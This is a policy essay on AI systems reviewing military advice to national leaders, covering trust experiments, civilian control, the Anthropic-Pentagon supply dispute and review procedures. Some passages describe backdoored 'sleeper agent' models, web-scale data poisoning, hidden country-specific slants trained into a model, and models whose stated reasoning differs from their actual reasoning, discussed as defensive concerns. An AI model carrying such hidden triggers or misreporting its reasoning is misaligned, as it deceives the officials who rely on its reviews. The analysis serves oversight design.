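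In the last of the four experiments, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent of the time. The reverse happened with the Israeli personnel. One reason may be that the experiment's questions had low stakes, whereas a strike could kill civilians. Another may be that people conversed with the AI, since Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded people much more effectively than a bare statement of the answer it favoured. A president who questioned an AI at length, as Trump did with Grok, might therefore be more likely to be misled by its errors than one who read a printed summary.

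Other experiments show that people often accept wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted an AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot mistakes, but not much.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong, so that relying on it would not be a sensible short cut.

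In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In the second, which used wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In a later experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent.

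Marcoccia and colleagues then offered ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten for each mistake. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with access to the AI consulted it slightly less often than without the incentives, and got 17 per cent of their answers right instead of 10. They still hardly ever declined to answer. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a review attached to every options paper would. When money was at stake, people without AI declined 39 per cent of the questions, compared with 7 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer.

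A film trivia quiz with a ten-cent incentive is very different from a decision about war, but the willingness to say "I don't know" matters a great deal in advice on using force. If planners have no basis for estimating how an adversary will respond to a blockade, the president needs to hear that. An AI reviewer that supplied a plausible figure might make the president and the advisers more confident without giving them better information.

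### An AI at the National Security Council

Presidents usually discuss such decisions with other people, who may correct or reinforce one another's trust in a machine. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, explored this at a workshop for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They gave a group of technology and regional experts an invented crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan, then offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences.

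Before they would trust the AI's proposals, the experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended each option, and to compare its recommendations with the views of the people at the table. This took time, so the AI could slow a decision down even if it analysed data faster than any staff could.

Chivvis and Kavanagh think the delay might cause the United States to lose the initiative to a faster opponent. But they also think a slower discussion could be a better one if the AI challenged the leaders' assumptions, argued against the plan they preferred or made sure they had considered the main alternatives. The AI could also stop them from fixating on the first option they heard or giving too much weight to the latest report.

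The AI could equally make groupthink worse. If everyone in the meeting thought it knew more than they did, they might converge on its view, especially under time pressure. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, had an intimidating reputation that would have made a junior analyst hesitate to contradict him. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that an AI with that kind of standing could end up running the meeting even if people formally made the decision.

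They also expect the department that builds the system to gain influence, because its assumptions would shape the advice. The Department of Defense has more money for such systems than the State Department, so the advice could reflect a more military view of the crisis.

The workshop was a discussion among experts about a hypothetical AI system, with no comparison group that lacked one. It can show what could happen, but not how often a real council would question an AI or defer to it. The experts were also there to discuss the system, so they had good reason to be curious about it. A sleep-deprived cabinet might not ask the questions they did. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the outcome could depend on how much experience the group already had with the AI and how well the group understood its limits.

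### How much of this applies to presidents and ministers?

None of these studies tested a head of government or a cabinet minister, and most of the tasks were very different from theirs. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, "rather than elites working in the White House". Identifying aircraft also has a correct answer that people can learn to recognise, unlike a president's question about whether a blockade is worth the risk.

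People need feedback to learn how far to trust an AI, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to political leaders, who get very little feedback. Most leaders make only a few decisions to use force, and they never see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If an AI warned against a war that then went badly, the president still could not tell whether the AI had assessed that war well or would have warned against any war. Leaders are in a similar position to the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned the right answers. Those participants trusted a consistently wrong AI as readily as a consistently right one.

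Their aides could more easily learn how often the reviewer is right, at least for some findings. If it reports that a caveat disappeared between two drafts, an aide can check within minutes. After 50 such checks, the aide would have a fair idea of how often the reviewer is right about missing caveats. That record would be little evidence of how accurate its forecasts are, but staff impressed by it might wrongly trust the forecasts too.

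It is harder to predict whether leaders would trust AI too much or too little. High stakes made the Israeli personnel warier of the AI, and decisions about war have very high stakes. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research in which confident people unfairly rejected automated advice, and top politicians are usually confident. On the other hand, many leaders have little technical knowledge and little time, and may know AI mainly as an agreeable chatbot.

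The same person could rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. A president who wants the blockade might accept a favourable review without reading the evidence and dismiss an unfavourable one as a computer's opinion. On average over many decisions, this president would seem to trust the AI about the right amount. The experiments would mostly miss this pattern, because their participants had no political reason to want an aircraft to be hostile or a film character's car to be red. A British prime minister might find it harder to be so selective, because cabinet colleagues who share responsibility for the decision could ask to see the review and question how the AI produced its findings. An American president can decide with a handful of people who have no obligation to ask about the review.

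## Would AI review strengthen or weaken civilian control of the military?

The president would keep the legal right to ignore an AI reviewer's findings, but a review could still make some people's advice harder to reject and other people's easier to dismiss. Military officers might gain influence, as might the civilians who question them, the president at everyone else's expense, or whoever owns or supplies the system. No government is known to use AI review at this level, so the evidence is mostly arguments, plus one long court dispute over a supplier's influence on its model.

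### Could officers become harder to overrule?

*The New Unequal Dialogue* (Echevarria 2020), an essay its author describes as speculative, argues that officers would gain power over politicians. Military advice is currently a matter of experienced opinion, so a civilian can answer it with another opinion. Echevarria expects AI analysis of past campaigns, war games and simulations to remove mistaken assumptions and bring the advice closer to fact. The public would come to trust the software if it consistently beat human judgement, even if it were not flawless. A politician who overruled the advice would then take the blame if the war went badly. Americans already think much more highly of officers than of politicians. Leaders would start to defer to the military without admitting it, which would make the military supreme in practice, though not in law.

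Echevarria applies this to two cases. Paul Wolfowitz could dismiss General Shinseki's troop estimate because it rested on the general's experience, and an estimate backed by AI analysis would have been harder to dismiss. General McChrystal's 2009 assessment of Afghanistan already put heavy pressure on President Obama, and Echevarria asks readers to imagine the pressure if it had also cited a respected analytics organisation with a huge database of counterinsurgency campaigns.

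His argument is weakest where it moves from better software to a proven record. His example of useful analytics is West Point's football team, which uses analytics to decide whether to risk a play on its last attempt or kick the ball away. The gamble succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time in 2018 and 66.7 per cent in 2019. The team faces this choice many times a season and learns within seconds whether it chose well. But a president may order one blockade in eight years, so the public would have almost no record for judging the software.

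Politicians might defer anyway, because they could fear being blamed for overruling the software however accurate it was. Suppose a failed operation does a president 1 unit of political damage if the president followed advice that had passed an AI review, and 3 units if the president overruled that advice. The president thinks the recommended option has a 40 per cent chance of failing and an alternative has a 20 per cent chance. The expected damage is 0.4 units from following the advice (0.4 × 1) and 0.6 units from overruling it (0.2 × 3). A president who cared only about blame would therefore choose the option that was twice as likely to fail. These figures are invented, and most presidents care about more than blame. The extra blame also depends on the public finding out about the review, but that could happen quickly, as McChrystal's assessment leaked within weeks.

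An unfavourable review would have the opposite effect. If it reported three serious flaws in the recommendation, overruling the officers would become much safer. Echevarria is describing officers who use AI to support their own advice, whereas a reviewer that looks for faults should produce both favourable and unfavourable reviews. Officers would gain mainly if approval became routine.

It is also unclear how much of this deference would be harmful. Echevarria himself asks whether a more equal dialogue might benefit the republic. If better evidence shows that the navy can keep up a blockade for only 45 days, a president who accepts the figure gives up no authority. Deference would be harmful if it extended to whether the captured ships are worth a war, which nobody can answer from a database of campaigns.

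### Could civilians question officers without relying on them?

A deputy secretary of defense who doubts a figure in an options paper usually has to ask the staff that produced it. An AI reviewer could check the figure against the annexes first, so the deputy secretary would know what to ask.

This could change officers' behaviour even if the reviewer missed most distortions. Suppose, in the terms of Feaver's theory, that inflating a troop estimate is worth 2 units to an officer and that getting caught costs 10. If civilians notice one inflated estimate in ten, the expected cost is 1, and inflating pays. If a reviewer raises the detection rate to three in ten, the expected cost is 3, and it no longer does. This reviewer would deter the officer while still missing 70 per cent of inflated estimates. (These figures are invented too.)

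Civilians would still depend on the officers' data, however, and probably long after they stopped depending on the officers' conclusions. The armed forces own the war plans, the readiness reports and the logistics tables. A model in the Secretary's office can find that the claim of 90 days at sea depends on an ally's port, but only if the table mentions the port. Officers who know that civilians' software will read the table have a new reason to be careful about what they put in it.

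Civilians can also be wrong. Some later research disputes Shinseki's estimate, but Echevarria thinks its accuracy matters less than the fact that Wolfowitz and Donald Rumsfeld were badly wrong. An AI review that covered only military papers would have checked Shinseki's estimate for flaws but not Wolfowitz's rebuttal. It would have strengthened civilian control in that case and made the decision worse.

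### A president who needs fewer advisers

Civilian control is usually shared by the president and other civilians, including the Secretary of Defense, the rest of the cabinet and Congress. AI could also strengthen the president against the others. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith discusses this possibility with Alan Rozenshtein, a fellow law professor who believes AI could greatly increase presidents' control over the executive branch within three to five years.

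Rozenshtein imagines an "oracle" that learns the president's preferences from speeches and posts. Officials would have to clear their decisions with it. White House staff would correct it using the president's reactions to a sample of its rulings. He compares AI with the telegraph, which let Abraham Lincoln direct the Civil War from Washington, although General George McClellan readily ignored Lincoln's messages.

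Goldsmith doubts that a model could learn such preferences well enough. His example is an American attack on a suspected drug-smuggling boat, in which the commander ordered a second strike. President Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have approved, as long as it brought no bad publicity. If an informed observer and the president disagree about what the president wanted, a model would have trouble predicting it too. Rozenshtein answers that the oracle only has to predict better than officials do. But he concedes that it would help least with prominent decisions made close to the president, where the people involved already know what the president wants.

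That concession is narrower than it seems, because a recommendation on war starts at a combatant command, far from the president. If planners there had to check their options with an oracle, an option that the president seemed likely to dislike could be dropped before any senior officer saw it. This would automate what politicised staffs already do when they trim advice to please the leader. An oracle checks whether the president would like a paper rather than whether it is sound, which is a reviewer's job, but an office could turn either into the other by rewriting its instructions. Goldsmith also points out that presidents learn from debate between departments. A president who favours a blockade may reconsider on hearing that the navy cannot sustain one, but an oracle that had learned only the earlier preference would have screened out that warning.

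Without an oracle, a president could still ask a chatbot, as Trump did with Grok before the capture of Nicolás Maduro. With an official reviewer, the president could also order reviews only of unwelcome advice. At the error rate assumed earlier, the reviewer would raise at least one false objection to more than half of sound papers containing 40 claims, and the president could tell the cabinet that the AI had found mistakes in them.

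Civilian control, narrowly defined, would survive all of this because an elected civilian would still make every decision. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would still have a statutory duty to report the other chiefs' dissent. But no statute can make a president take that dissent seriously, and an AI-written list of faults would give the president a respectable reason to dismiss it.

### The ministry with the best system

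Departments compete for influence over decisions, and the experts at Carnegie's workshop expected the department that built the AI to gain influence. If a defence ministry had a far better system than the foreign ministry, it might come to have more influence even on diplomatic questions. In the case of the strait, the Pentagon could present 500 simulated blockades, while the State Department might present an ambassador's cable reporting that the hostile government is looking for a way to back down without embarrassment. The cable could matter more than the simulations, but it would look like one person's impression.

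Any department can rent a leading commercial model, so the size of the defence ministry's advantage probably depends on its data, secure computers and staff with time to run the software. Echevarria predicts an arms race in analytics, in which people argue about whose analysis to trust. He expects the company with the best record of predictions to become the "Harvard of strategic analytics" and charge accordingly, which would favour the richest department. But, as with his argument about officers, the record of predictions about war may be too short to show which company is best. Rival systems could also help a president, who would hear two analyses and could ask why they differed.

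A department can also lose its AI system suddenly. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes an instruction inside the State Department to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to stop. If both departments had been using Claude to check advice on Iran, the State Department could have lost access at once, while the Pentagon kept using it into the war.

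### The supplier as a third party

Buying analysis from a company brings what Echevarria calls a "third interlocutor" into the dialogue between civilians and officers. He doubts it would reliably help the civilians. American courts have since had to consider, in the Anthropic dispute, how much power a supplier keeps over a model after selling it.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In a memorandum, the Pentagon's Emil Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He warned that the company could alter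 the model's behaviour during a military operation and that the model might contain hidden biases.

In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under one of the laws. By then nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The company also cannot see what officials ask. It can make changes only by training a new version, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government's lawyers instead cited the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Judge Rita Lin found no grounds to suspect this, and held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public.

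On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In the opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. It held that the company's motives did not matter, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's critique, says the majority read "manipulate" in the law to mean only skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant subversion by deceptive means.

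The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Bot Mutiny notes that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other, narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Neither case was about advice, but the facts help show what a supplier could do to an AI review. A company that cannot see the questions would not know that a president was considering a blockade, and it could not change the review at the time. It would have to train a slant into the model beforehand. The slant could be general, such as rating every use of force as riskier than it is, or it could appear only when a paper mentioned a particular country. The Pentagon's tests might catch a general slant, but one tied to a particular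 country would be much harder to find. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The same is true of every other supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Anthropic would therefore only transfer this influence to another company.

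The government does have an argument from civilian control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's side, Thayer (2026) objects that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces uncertain about what they can rely on. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and a company that barred its model from reading plans for nuclear war would in effect decide which recommendations got an AI review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. That seems a sufficient answer as long as other suppliers exist.

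The appeals court's ruling may increase the Pentagon's power over suppliers more than it reduces their power over the Pentagon. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A company in that position might hesitate to sell an AI reviewer that regularly embarrassed the Pentagon's leaders, much as an officer hesitates to bring them bad news. This is a guess about how companies would react, since the case concerned contract terms, not unwelcome findings. But the drafts a reviewer needs are on the Pentagon's networks, and a Secretary who can exclude a supplier can also decide which company's model reads them.

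### How would advisers adapt?

Officers would learn to write advice that passes the AI's review, just as other writers learn what their readers want. Nobody seems to have studied this among military staffs. The closest discussion is Echevarria's prediction that the armed forces would censure some commanders for departing from the official analytics' recommendations and relieve others for failing to see when to override them. An officer who feared both would probably find it safest to agree with the machine and keep a record of doing so.

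Military advisers can avoid objections from an AI reviewer by writing less. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound claims, cutting a paper from 40 sound claims to 10 reduces the chance of at least one false objection from 55 per cent to about 18 per cent. The easiest claims to cut are the caveats and the reasons behind a judgement, but a president needs those most. A leader who judged papers by the number of objections would therefore tend to prefer a vague paper to a candid one.

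Staff could also run the same model on their own drafts. This would often help, because they would find and restore the missing condition about the ally's port. But an officer who wanted to steer the president could use the model's comments to learn which slants it doesn't detect.

Other advisers would stop writing things down. Suppose a commander doubts that the ally will ever open its port, because the ally's defence minister said so over dinner. The commander might not want that remark in a file that software searches, especially after intelligence officials reportedly faced AI screening of their emails for disloyalty. The commander would then tell the Chairman by telephone or not at all. The reviewer would find no objection in the file and report that there was none, which could mislead the president more than having no review.

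Moving candid advice into conversation is not always harmful. General Caine gives his advice confidentially, and many advisers are franker in private. But it does disadvantage people who don't take part in the conversation, such as the Secretary of State or members of a later inquiry.

AI review is most likely to discourage dissent that no document supports. A logistician with 25 years at sea may sense that crews will wear out sooner than the planning table predicts. An AI reviewer that traces every claim to a source would accurately report that nothing in the file supports this one. The logistician might take that as a mark against them and keep quiet next time, even though leaders consult experienced officers partly for such judgements. A junior planner would probably stop speaking up before a general did.

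These worries have good replies. Officers already write for readers who want agreement, and it is in most ways better to write for a review that checks for sources and consistent caveats. A visible review could also protect an honest adviser. If a review in 2003 had shown that Shinseki's figure had a stated basis and that Wolfowitz's rebuttal had none, rebuking Shinseki publicly would have been riskier. If a warning disappears between two drafts, the officer who wrote it can later prove that it was there.

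This protection works better against colleagues and superiors than against the president. Trump wrote that Caine expected a war with Iran to be "easily won". A list of Caine's recorded warnings would have contradicted him, but only for people with access to it, and several of them had already heard the warnings in person. A nervous officer might also leave an awkward point for the reviewer to raise. That might be safer for the officer, but if the seniors in the Korean experiment are any guide, the point might then fail to persuade.

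### What depends on who runs the reviewer

Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that power increasingly comes from the ability to structure choices. She is writing about commanders who try to limit an enemy's options, but her point also applies to whoever decides which papers an AI reviewer reads and what it looks for.

| Who runs the reviewer | Who would probably gain | How |
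|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff | Officers | Their advice arrives already marked as checked |
| Secretary of Defense's office | The Secretary | It sees the officers' drafts and chooses which findings to pass on |
| White House | The president | It chooses whose advice to check |
| Several departments, each with its own | No one clearly, though the richest has an edge | Each can challenge the others' findings |

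Whether officers or civilians gain from AI review therefore depends heavily on who controls the system. The president's gain depends less on who controls it, because a president who dislikes the official reviewer can use a commercial chatbot instead, and the Pentagon cannot prevent that.

The supplier would keep its influence under any of these arrangements. A government could train its own model, but the agency that trained it would have the same influence, along with a direct interest in the advice. Advisers would also adapt to whoever controlled the system. If the Joint Staff did, planners would mostly worry about contradicting the Chairman's own system. If the White House did, they would worry about who was reading their drafts, and would probably leave more of their candid advice unrecorded.

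## What procedures and rules would AI review need?

An AI reviewer will catch few mistakes if it tends to make the same ones as the drafters. Suppose 20 of every 100 options papers contain a serious error and the reviewer misses 30 per cent of those errors. Six flawed papers in 100 then reach the leader. If the staff wrote the papers with the same model that reviews them, more errors are likely to get through, because a model will often fail to flag a bad assumption that it wrote itself. If it misses 80 per cent of the errors, 16 flawed papers reach the leader. An independent reviewer that missed half the errors would let through 10. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a government might prefer a weaker model that makes different mistakes.

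A second model bought from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. The eight models in the CSIS foreign policy tests came from several developers and shared a slant, and a false intelligence report could mislead any number of models. A ministry could measure the overlap by planting errors in old papers and counting how many get past both models. If each model misses 30 per cent of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, about 9 in every 100 should get past both. If 25 do, the models have much the same blind spots.

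The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells agencies to obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers, so a reviewer could use a different model from the drafters. But it also tells them to share AI tools across the national security agencies where possible, which would make the Joint Staff and the White House more likely to rely on the same model.

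### Before the leader reads the review

An early review, at the combatant command, gives planners time to work out a missing option, but it cannot catch later changes, like those that distorted the blockade memo. A review of the final papers would catch those changes, but by then several senior people have agreed to the text and may have only an hour to reopen it. The obvious compromise is to have the model review the first draft in full, then quickly compare versions just before the papers go to the president. But this gives staff two chances to learn what the model overlooks.

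The president and the main advisers could also write down their own estimates before they see the review. Suppose four advisers estimate the blockade's chance of success at 30, 40, 55 and 70 per cent, and the review then gives 41. If they had read the review first, all four might have said about 40, and the president would not have learned that one of them thought the chance was 70 per cent. That adviser may be wrong, or may know something that is not in the file. Writing first also gives people a chance to say "I don't know", which participants in the film quiz almost stopped doing once they had an AI's answer.

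But people tend to defend a view once they have written it down. Some advisers would also write something bland, because a leaked note in which the Secretary of Defense gave a war a 30 per cent chance would do political damage. The West Point experiment cannot show whether writing first helps, because every cadet answered before seeing the AI's advice. A ministry would have to test this by having some groups write first and others not.

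### Who runs it, and who may answer it

The Australian project that Erskine led produced proposals for several bodies that could oversee AI in decisions on force, and a reviewer could work within any of them. The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht proposes an advisory body within the military, with strong links to the political and legal systems. Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies public policy in Tokyo, would have Australia's existing net assessment staff challenge AI-assisted analysis. The engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest an independent regulator, and see nuclear safety as a possible starting point.

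A body inside the armed forces would see drafts early, but the officers it was checking might control its staff's promotions. Sienknecht would also include decision-makers and AI developers in this body, which would add expertise but make it somewhat less independent. A regulator would be harder to pressure but would rarely see a war plan in time to comment. It could still choose and test the model while another office ran the reviews, which would make it harder for one office to slant the result, though more people would need access to secret material.

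The people who set up the reviewer also need some protection. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, call them integrators, because they fit a developer's model into an organisation and explain it to the users. In decisions on war, the users are few and powerful, and they can overrule an integrator who objects or dismiss one who works on contract. Software companies often test a design by giving different versions to large groups of users, but integrators cannot do this when the user is one president.

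If integrators add too many safeguards, a leader may find the official system tiresome and turn to a public chatbot instead. Müller and colleagues compare this with the Signal affair of 2025, when senior American officials discussed an impending attack in Yemen on a commercial messaging app and accidentally included a journalist. The app's encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether the app was suitable for such discussions on ordinary phones.

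The adviser should probably have a right of reply. In the earlier illustration, 12 of the reviewer's 28 flags were false alarms, and the planners would often be the first to recognize them. They could explain, for example, that the ally had agreed that morning to open its port. A reply also makes it harder for a president to use a list of supposed faults against an unwelcome paper.

Advisers who have a right to reply to the AI's findings might use it to negotiate the wording. If the Joint Staff can get a finding reworded before the president sees it, the review will be softened in the same way as the original advice. Limiting the adviser to one short reply, printed beside the finding, would avoid most of this. The adviser could dispute the finding but not edit it, and the president would have perhaps half a page more to read.

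### What to log, and who may read it

Müller and colleagues recommend recording everything that goes into the model and comes out of it. For a review, the log should include the model's version, its instructions, the documents it received and every run, so that an office cannot hide unfavourable runs.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend preserving the model's written reasoning in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS. They argue that this would make the output explainable and open to audit. The written reasoning might help an auditor find a document the model misread, but Müller and colleagues point out that models have sometimes given explanations that differ from the reasoning they used. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that nobody can audit particular points inside a machine-learning system's path to a decision. If they are right, the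 inputs and the quoted passages are better evidence than the model's explanation of its reasoning.

A complete log would also show which officer weakened which sentence. If political appointees can search it, staff will raise their doubts by telephone instead of in writing. But if nobody outside the review office can read it, that office can hide its own mistakes. One compromise would be to give the leader the findings and seal the full log, which an inspector general or a legislative committee could open after a set period or a serious failure. Congress would probably have to write this into law, because a president could otherwise order an agency to open the log. Even then, a president might contest the restriction.

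Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, recommends in a brief for Erskine's project that defence departments be open about AI errors and review them much as they review civilian casualties. Errors are easier to investigate after a strike, when there is visible damage. An AI review that failed to mention a limited option would leave no such damage, so somebody would have to sample old reviews to find these failures.

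### Secret and false information

A model that can read every file can compare the navy's figures with the most secret intelligence. But one system then has access to all that material, and its summary could reveal a source to people not cleared to know about it. Running a separate review inside each restricted programme is safer, but no reviewer would notice that a report in one programme contradicted an assumption in another. A small cleared team could compare the separate findings by hand, though slowly.

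AI may also start to affect which files a reviewer can see. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon announced a trial of AI for managing classified information in October 2026. The memo behind the trial cited "dysfunction" in the existing procedures. Better classification could give a reviewer access to more of the file. But if the software gave the logisticians' objection too high a classification, the reviewer would never receive it, so the index of missing documents should show when a document is missing because of its classification.

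False information is harder to handle than missing information because the file looks complete. An adversary could plant a report or feed sensors a false signal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Müller and colleagues describe a cruder method, in which an adversary fills millions of web pages with advice never to attack a certain country, hoping that developers will train a model on them.

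Security checks on the data would help, and so would repeating the review with one document removed at a time. Suppose the 60 per cent chance that the neighbour will close its border rests on a single intercepted message, and would be only 20 per cent without it. If the blockade has a 55 per cent chance of success with the border closed and a 20 per cent chance with it open, its overall chance would fall from 41 to 27 per cent (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.20). The president would then know that 14 points of the estimate depend on that message, though not whether the message is genuine. This method takes many more runs and will not expose a deception that the adversary has spread across several sources.

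### When there is too little time

Osonde Osoba, in another brief for Erskine's project, describes a hypothetical crisis in which AI safeguards slow a government's decisions enough to weaken deterrence. Neil Renic replies, in effect, that some slack is worth keeping because a process with no spare time cannot adapt to the unexpected. Both argue from imagined or analogous cases, and the right balance between speed and slack depends on how long the government has to decide.

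| Time before the decision | Possible review | What the leader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Several days | All the steps, with the adviser's reply | Some staff time |
| A few hours | Compare the drafts and trace the main claims | The search for missing options and past cases |
| Minutes | None, but the paper discloses any use of AI | Any check on the advice |

The last row matters most for nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a president might have minutes to respond to a warning of attack, though other crises could allow days or weeks. In the shortest cases, nobody may have time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Shanahan would therefore require staff to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take only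 a sentence, but it would not tell the president what to do with the information. Reviewing standing plans in peacetime would be more useful, since planners could correct any faults before a crisis.

Any exemption for urgent cases also gives staff a way to avoid the review. An office that expects criticism can finish its paper late and declare an emergency. Requiring a named official to approve each exemption, and reviewing the paper afterwards, would discourage this without delaying the decision.

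### Who answers for the decision?

Erskine argues that responsibility stays with the political and military leaders and the executive and legislative bodies that already hold it, and that an AI's guidance "neither redirects nor dilutes" it. Leaders may feel otherwise, because a system that appears to have weighed the case for war can seem to share the blame for it. Erskine wants such systems to include built-in reminders of their limits, but these may have little effect, as seems to be true of warning people about sycophancy.

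In the blockade case, the president would answer for ordering the blockade, whether or not the review supported it. The Chairman would answer for the recommendation and for the reply to each finding. The integrators would answer for the instructions, the choice of documents and any known weakness they failed to disclose. If they had asked for the logisticians' objection and a superior refused to release it, that superior should take the blame for its absence.

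Sienknecht worries about a "responsibility gap", since a machine cannot be morally or legally responsible for what it does. Sienknecht proposes proxy responsibility, in which people take indirect responsibility for the machine through the oversight body. This remedy suits a weapon that fires on its own better than a review that a person reads. A review is more likely to leave too many people sharing the blame. The president can blame the review, the review office can blame the model, and the supplier can blame the documents. Another committee could become one more party to blame unless the rules define exactly what it is responsible for.

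International law deals with the state as a whole. Deeks finds that the rules on when a state may use force are known, but that the law gives very little guidance on how carefully a state must act to comply with them. Deeks argues that states must now at least act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. In the brief for the Australian project, Deeks adds that if an AI error leads a state to use force, the state will probably be in breach unless its mistake was honest and reasonable or it has another recognised legal excuse.

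Suppose an AI review wrongly reports that the hostile government has ordered its missile crews to fire on American ships, and the president strikes first. Under Deeks's standard, the president's sincere belief would not be enough unless the United States could also show that it had acted reasonably, for instance by testing the system, protecting it against planted data and having a person read the intercepted order.

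Legal scholars disagree about how much a state's intention matters. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* argues that a state can break the United Nations Charter's ban on force without meaning to, as long as it caused the force. That dispute matters most when a machine attacks by itself. A president who orders a strike after reading a review intends to use force, so the question would be whether a mistaken belief excuses it. On the law of targeting, *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* concludes that AI complicates individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for the responsibility of states. The same is probably true of AI review.

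A review could also weaken a government's legal defence. If the log includes a finding that the evidence of an imminent attack was doubtful, and the president struck anyway, the government would find it harder to argue that a mistaken strike was reasonable. That should make leaders take such findings seriously, but it could also lead government lawyers to advise against asking for a review.

### The existing rules

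Trump's June memorandum, which replaced the Biden administration's, is the main American policy on AI in national security. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, controllable and "steerable". It also bars suppliers from being able to disable a system, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. But it does not specifically address the quality of advice to a president, or require staff to disclose that AI helped to write it. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to legal and constitutional protections.

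Some of the memorandum's requirements would have both benefits and risks in an AI reviewer. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives, is useful in most software, but in a reviewer it also helps an office that wants gentler findings. The ban on ideological bias could stop an office from slanting the model, but it could also give an official grounds to complain about a finding that is merely unwelcome.

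The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Either document might cover advice, but outsiders cannot check the annex. The same deadline applied to updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The department does not seem to have announced a new version, but it may still have met the deadline.

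The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action for a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update to the directive would prevent attacks on American troops, including through faulty targeting recommendations. A directive that addressed both concerns would still not cover a model that checks a memo for the president, because that model selects no targets.

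According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. That could help a buyer reject an unreliable model. But a good model can still produce a bad review if an office withholds a document, so the assessment would also need to cover how each office uses the model.

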